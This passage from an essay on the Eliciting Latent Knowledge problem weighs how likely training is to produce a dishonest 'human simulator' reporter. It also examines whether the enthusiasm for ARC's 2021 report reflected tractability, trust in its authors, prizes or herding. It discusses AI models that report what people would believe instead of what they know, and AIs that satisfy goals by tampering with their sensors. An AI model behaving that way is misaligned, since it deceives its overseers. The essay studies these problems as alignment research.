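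The claim about practice does not follow from the theorem, which shows only that a strategy may produce a dishonest agent, without giving a probability. Suppose training chooses among reporters that fit the data, and each extra bit of length halves a reporter's chances. If the direct translator and the human simulator from the earlier Game of Life example are the only two candidates, a few cells more or less in each pattern decide the outcome:

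| Cells in each pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator | Chance of an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 | 2,990 bits | 3,000 bits | 99.9% |
| 500 | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 50% |
| 502 | 3,010 bits | 3,000 bits | 0.1% |

None of these rows guarantees honesty, but a developer would care a great deal about which one described a real system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is optimistic about such odds. Its case for a safe AI predictor includes the claim that deceptive predictors are exponentially rare, and it discusses ELK as one of the objections. In ARC's counterexamples, by contrast, the dishonest reporter is the simpler one.

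An Alignment Forum post suggested two reasons why ELK might be solvable in practice even if it is impossible in general. An AI's concepts might be close enough to people's that the translation between them is short. Or there might be no hard limit to what people can learn through science, so they could learn what the AI knows without using many more resources than it took to train it. The success of simple probes on the quirky models somewhat supports the first possibility.

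Harris and colleagues also find hope in evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that they get better at this with scale. This ability would make honest answers possible, but training would still have to favour them.

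## What the enthusiasm measured

Nobody knows whether worst-case ELK has a solution, so it is unclear whether its early enthusiasts judged it correctly. The reasons for their enthusiasm are easier to work out, because they left votes, comments and contest entries, and a few explained their interest.

### The rival explanations

Perhaps readers were enthusiastic because they thought the problem was tractable. ARC had written that it was not stuck, and someone who worked through the counterexamples might have come to agree. If so, we would expect the people who had studied ELK longest to have been the most hopeful and to have kept working on it after the prizes ended.

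Perhaps readers believed ELK was promising because they trusted Christiano, Cotra and Xu. If so, the three authors' other posts should have done about as well, people should have recommended the report without finishing it, and the same text from an unknown writer should have attracted much less notice.

People may instead have liked what came with the problem: a clear story about a diamond, a game anyone could join, prize money, a possible job at ARC and the company of other newcomers in Berkeley. If so, earlier and drier accounts of the problem, including Christiano's, should have drawn less enthusiasm, and activity should have dropped after the contest ended.

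The first explanation has the weakest evidence. ARC's own researchers had studied ELK longest and stayed hopeful, but they had chosen the problem. Karnofsky and West each spent days on it and thought their entries did little to solve it. Forum proposals stopped within seven months of the contest's deadline. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) proved that some kinds of training can't guarantee an honest AI, and at that time nobody had found a kind that could.

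Money can't fully explain the enthusiasm either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid an average of about $1,390 per proposal received, which gave people a good reason to enter. But four people had suggested ideas worth paying for before ARC announced any prizes.

Some of the enthusiasm may have had nothing to do with tractability. The report came fourth in the Review. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* says the three sizes of vote meant roughly that a post was "good", "important" or "extremely important". A voter who thought ELK was extremely important but hopeless could honestly have given it the largest vote.

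### When enthusiasm is evidence

Let *T* mean that ELK is tractable, in the sense that steady work by a few dozen researchers would solve it within ten years. Let *E* mean that the report gets an enthusiastic reception. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *T* once someone has observed *E*:

*P*(*T* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*T*) ÷ [*P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*T*) + *P*(*E* | not *T*) × *P*(not *T*)]

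All the numbers in the table are invented. In both rows the observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that ELK is tractable.

| Audience | Chance of enthusiasm if ELK is tractable | Chance of enthusiasm if it isn't | Probability that ELK is tractable, given enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly checks the arguments | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Mostly responds to names, prizes and presentation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |

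Starting from a 0.2 probability that the problem is tractable, enthusiasm from the first audience raises it to (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.43. Enthusiasm from the second raises it only to 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. The second audience is more likely to be enthusiastic whether or not the problem is tractable, so its enthusiasm is very weak evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely enthusiasm is if the problem is tractable than if it isn't, which is 3 times for the first audience and 1.125 times for the second. A bigger crowd or a higher score doesn't strengthen the evidence if an intractable problem would have drawn nearly the same response.

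The lack of a solution in the five years since the report is also evidence against tractability, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends on how much work was done. Suppose the observer has reached a 43% probability that ELK is tractable. If serious work would have had an even chance of solving a tractable ELK by now, the lack of a solution lowers that probability to 27%. If hardly anyone was working on it and the chance was only 10%, the probability falls only to 40%. When direct work thinned out, the field lost most of the evidence that might have shown whether the enthusiasts were right.

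### Signs of trust in the authors

When Karnofsky urged people to enter the contest, he wrote that his high opinion of ARC's researchers was an important part of why ELK interested him more than most alignment theory did. He particularly liked their method. Alignment theory has few natural ways of showing whether an insight matters, and he worried that people could easily spend years on "fake progress". ARC's worst-case standard let it test and reject ideas quickly. This method is a better reason for enthusiasm than the researchers' fame, but it only suggests that ARC will find out efficiently whether its ideas work, which it could do even if none of them did.

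Other readers relied more heavily on the authors or on each other. The moderator who curated the report took the authors' word on how tractable the problem was. The report would have missed the Review's final ballot without a reviewer who had given up after a few pages and judged it largely by how much attention it had received. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* introduced ELK to his blog's wider audience as the work of an organisation "including familiar names like Paul Christiano". People were also interested in how Christiano worked. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which another researcher wrote after working with him on the same problem in 2021, offered a view of "what Paul-style research looks like from a non-Paul perspective".

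None of this shows that the names changed anyone's verdict. Testing that would require showing the same text to different readers under different names, which nobody did with the ELK report. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did it with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. Huber and colleagues report that they submitted the manuscript to a journal and randomly assigned 3,299 reviewers to five conditions that differed in the author name shown.

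| Author shown to reviewers | Share recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith only | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua only | 65% |

More of the people invited also agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. The famous author therefore got both more reviewers and better reviews, even though the reviewers were academics whose task was to assess the argument. A forum reader who skims a long report has less basis for judging it apart from the name. On the other hand, few people in any field are as eminent as a Nobel laureate, and Christiano's critics on LessWrong disagreed with him openly. The experiment makes it very plausible that the names helped the ELK report, but it does not show by how much.

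### The same authors' other posts

If the names had done most of the work, they should have done it for other posts as well. Seven posts by at least one of the three authors show how much their results varied in the same vote:

| Post from 2021 | Author | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|
| *Strong Evidence is Common* | Xu | 1st |
| The ELK report | Christiano, Cotra and Xu | 4th |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Christiano | 18th |
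| *My research methodology* | Christiano | 27th |
| *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* | Cotra | 62nd |
| *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* | Christiano | 73rd |
| *Decoupling deliberation from competition* | Christiano | 127th |

The most useful comparison is the post in 73rd place, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, because its question is almost the same as ELK's. Christiano asked whether an AI that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also be honest where they can't. His example was a language model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. People train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words. They then ask it a kind of question they didn't train it on, such as whether a French sentence sounds angry or sad. The model must know something about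 tone, since it uses tone to predict the next word, and bilingual speakers can check whether it reports what it knows.

Christiano guessed that this would fail without further help. He thought it would be more likely to work if people also rewarded the model for plausible answers about tone, since someone who knows no French can still tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer a question about the writer's mood. Such training would leave only models that tell the truth and models that have learned to bluff well, and he put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He knew of nobody planning the experiment and said he would love someone to run it. Mallen and colleagues later ran a similar test with their quirky models.

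Christiano's name was not enough to put a post on a closely related question near the top. But the post came 73rd out of 149 on the final ballot, from 452 nominated, which is not a bad result. It also differs from the ELK report in ways that would matter to voters. It is a single author's proposal for experiments, whereas the ELK report is a long theoretical work from a new organisation, and hundreds of people may have worked on it by the time of the vote. The comparison counts against the idea that voters simply rewarded Christiano, but it can't show whether they preferred the ELK report for its ideas, its presentation or the contest.

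Two other posts allow a more controlled comparison. In the first, from earlier in 2021, Christiano described an AI that learns to predict what people would say instead of answering honestly. He supposed that specifying the honest method takes 10,000 bits and the dishonest one 1,000, on top of a trillion for a model of the world. He did not yet know whether this was a fairly unimportant special case or one of the core difficulties of alignment. The second post added the mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's, and a hacked camera that shows a cat where there is none. It also considered requiring the translation between the two sets of concepts to be continuous. The same intuition was behind the proposal that later won Sam Marks $20,000.

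Neither post reached the Review's final ballot. The problem was no less tractable in those posts than in December, and Christiano was as well known. The report added a worked-out story, the builder-breaker game, two co-authors, an organisation that was hiring and an open invitation to take part, soon followed by prizes. This difference in reception is the best evidence that presentation and circumstances mattered a great deal.

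This evidence is not conclusive, because Christiano had warned that the first post was a work in progress and that most readers should wait for a clearer version. The second post now opens with a note that the ELK report supersedes it, so anyone who valued the idea had good reason to vote for the report instead. Other posts may have missed the ballot only because nobody reviewed them.

On LessWrong's list of 2021 posts, the ELK report has about 2.5 karma points per comment, against about 30 for Christiano's announcement of ARC. Readers commented on the report far more relative to its karma, so they were doing more than applauding it. A year later, Christiano's post on anomaly detection, which continued the same research, received 138 points, against 230 for the report. By then the contest was over, and he had warned that few people would understand the post.

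Specialists also seem to have liked the report better than the wider readership did. In LessWrong's *Best of Alignment Forum IV*, a collection that shows posts' LessWrong scores, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* has 254 points and the ELK report has 230. In the AI Alignment Forum's *A Moderate Update to your Artificial Priors*, which shows the votes of the Forum's own members, the report has 95 points and the story has 75. These members were better able to judge the technical content, so their votes are some evidence that it impressed them. But they were also more likely to know the authors, to want a job at ARC or to work on ELK themselves.

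### Earlier statements of the problem

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years. One earlier account, LessWrong's technical tutorial on ontology identification, even used diamond as its example. The task is to write a program, with unlimited computing power, that aims to produce as much diamond as possible. But the AI's representation of the world may change in ways its designers did not foresee. If the designers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, and the AI later models the world as fields with no atoms in it, the AI has to work out which arrangements of fields count as diamond. A direct translator has to do much the same when it finds a person's concept of a diamond inside the predictor.

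*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch of MIRI, set out eight research topics. One was how to make an AI pursue goals about the state of the world rather than its sensor readings. This is close to the SmartVault problem, because an AI with the goal of making its camera show a diamond could achieve it with a photograph of one.

Neither of these set off anything like the activity of early 2022. This fits the view that ELK succeeded because of what one Review voter called its packaging. It also fits the view that the authors' standing mattered, although Yudkowsky was at least as well known on LessWrong as Christiano. Tractability is another possible explanation, because a more precise statement can make a problem easier to work on. The ELK report gave people a definite task, to find a training method that survives a list of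 counterexamples, and they could tell within days whether an idea had failed. The problem of designing a diamond-making program with unlimited computing power gives people no comparable way to start.

The comparison cannot separate these explanations because too much else had changed. The Alignment Forum did not exist in 2016, and LessWrong's annual Review covers only posts from 2018 onwards, so the 2016 paper has no vote to compare with the ELK report's. By the end of 2021 the field had more money and more newcomers looking for a problem to work on, and language models had become good enough to make the question of what an AI knows seem less remote. The 2016 paper also covered eight topics, none of which had a $50,000 prize for a solution.

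### Votes that follow votes

Sincere admiration from many people can still be weak evidence if most of them followed the first few. In an information cascade, people reasonably treat earlier choices as evidence and make the same choice, so their agreement adds little new evidence.

Suppose there are two urns, one with two red balls for every blue one and the other with two blue for every red. Someone picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball in secret, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. If the first person says "red", the odds are 2 to 1 that it is the mostly red urn. If the second also says "red", they are 4 to 1. If the third person then draws a blue ball, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so "red" is still the better guess. Everyone after that is in the same position and should also say "red". Even after a hundred people have agreed, the odds are still 4 to 1, because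 only the first two revealed anything about the balls. There is a 1 in 5 chance that both of them drew the misleading colour and everyone else repeated their mistake.

The first announcements of ELK came from its authors. If one well-informed person's enthusiasm is three times as likely when ELK is tractable as when it isn't, one enthusiastic person raises the earlier 20% prior to 43%. Three who judge independently raise it to 87%, but if the second and third are only repeating the first, it stays at 43%.

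Herding of this kind has been easier to demonstrate with music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 people listen to and download songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split between eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Quality limited this only at the extremes, since songs that independent listeners liked most seldom flopped and those they liked least seldom became hits. The effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity,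 much as LessWrong's front page favours high-scoring posts.

ELK launched only once, so there are no parallel worlds to show how the report might otherwise have done. The participants in the experiment by Salganik and colleagues, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, were choosing songs to suit their own taste and had no argument to check. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where people talk to each other and critics and advertisers also influence them. Those conditions certainly applied to ELK in Berkeley.

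Votes on a discussion site are a closer match. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor altered the initial ratings of randomly chosen comments on a news site. Raising a comment's rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote it up and increased its final rating by 25% on average. Lowering a comment's rating had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

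Without herding, the ELK report's rank might hardly have changed, because other posts would have had less karma too. If herding raised only the report's karma, by the same 25%, then without herding the report would have had about 182 points instead of 228 and ranked about 78th among the posts of 2021 instead of joint 51st.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, pointed out that the news site did not sort comments by popularity, so the bias is probably worse on sites that do. A strong vote from an established LessWrong user also changes a post's score more than an ordinary vote does. But the experiment found herding only on some subjects, including politics and business, and none on information technology or economics, which are closer to a technical report on AI.

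Crowds also recover from bad starts more often than these results suggest. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the music ones, and found that the better option was gaining ground in all of them. In one example, 15% of people would choose the worse of two options on their own, but 95% of the early choices favour it. If later people split the difference between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. The two groups average 75%, so the next group feels less pressure and 45% choose the worse option. Its lead keeps shrinking until it disappears. In a new experiment with longer runs of choices, the better option won every time.

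The Review gave LessWrong a chance to make a correction of this kind. The report rose from joint 51st by karma to 4th, so its high place was not just a result of its early score. But van de Rijt's result applies where people can judge quality to some extent for themselves, and where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones. Readers who couldn't follow the counterexamples had little independent judgement with which to correct the crowd. He also defines the better option as the one most people would choose independently. A perfectly corrected vote would therefore show what LessWrong's readers valued, and they may have valued the report for reasons other than tractability. Independence is also a concern with the contest entries, many of which converged on a few ideas after everyone had started from the same report.

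### Whether it was reasonable to trust the authors

Most people can't check most technical claims, and relying on someone with a good record is often the best they can do. A newcomer with 20 hours to spare in January 2022 could reasonably defer to Christiano on which problems were worth the time, even if such deference explains most of the votes.

Karnofsky took a more demanding view, arguing that people who set aside their trust in experts and reason something through for themselves become better at judging whom to trust. This was part of his case for entering the contest, and it made ELK useful even to someone who had no chance of solving it. After a few days studying the counterexamples, a reader would know whether ARC's researchers argued carefully and admitted the gaps in their work.

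Christiano's record showed that he could identify important difficulties and describe them precisely. He had not yet solved one like ELK, so his record was a weaker guide to whether anyone could. He also had a stake in the problem, as did Karnofsky as a member of ARC's board. Readers who deferred to reputation had to decide whose judgment to trust, because Yudkowsky, who had worked on alignment for longer than Christiano, expected the approach to fail, as did Soares.

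Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A reader who accepted those estimates in December 2021 would have thought major progress unlikely over the next year.
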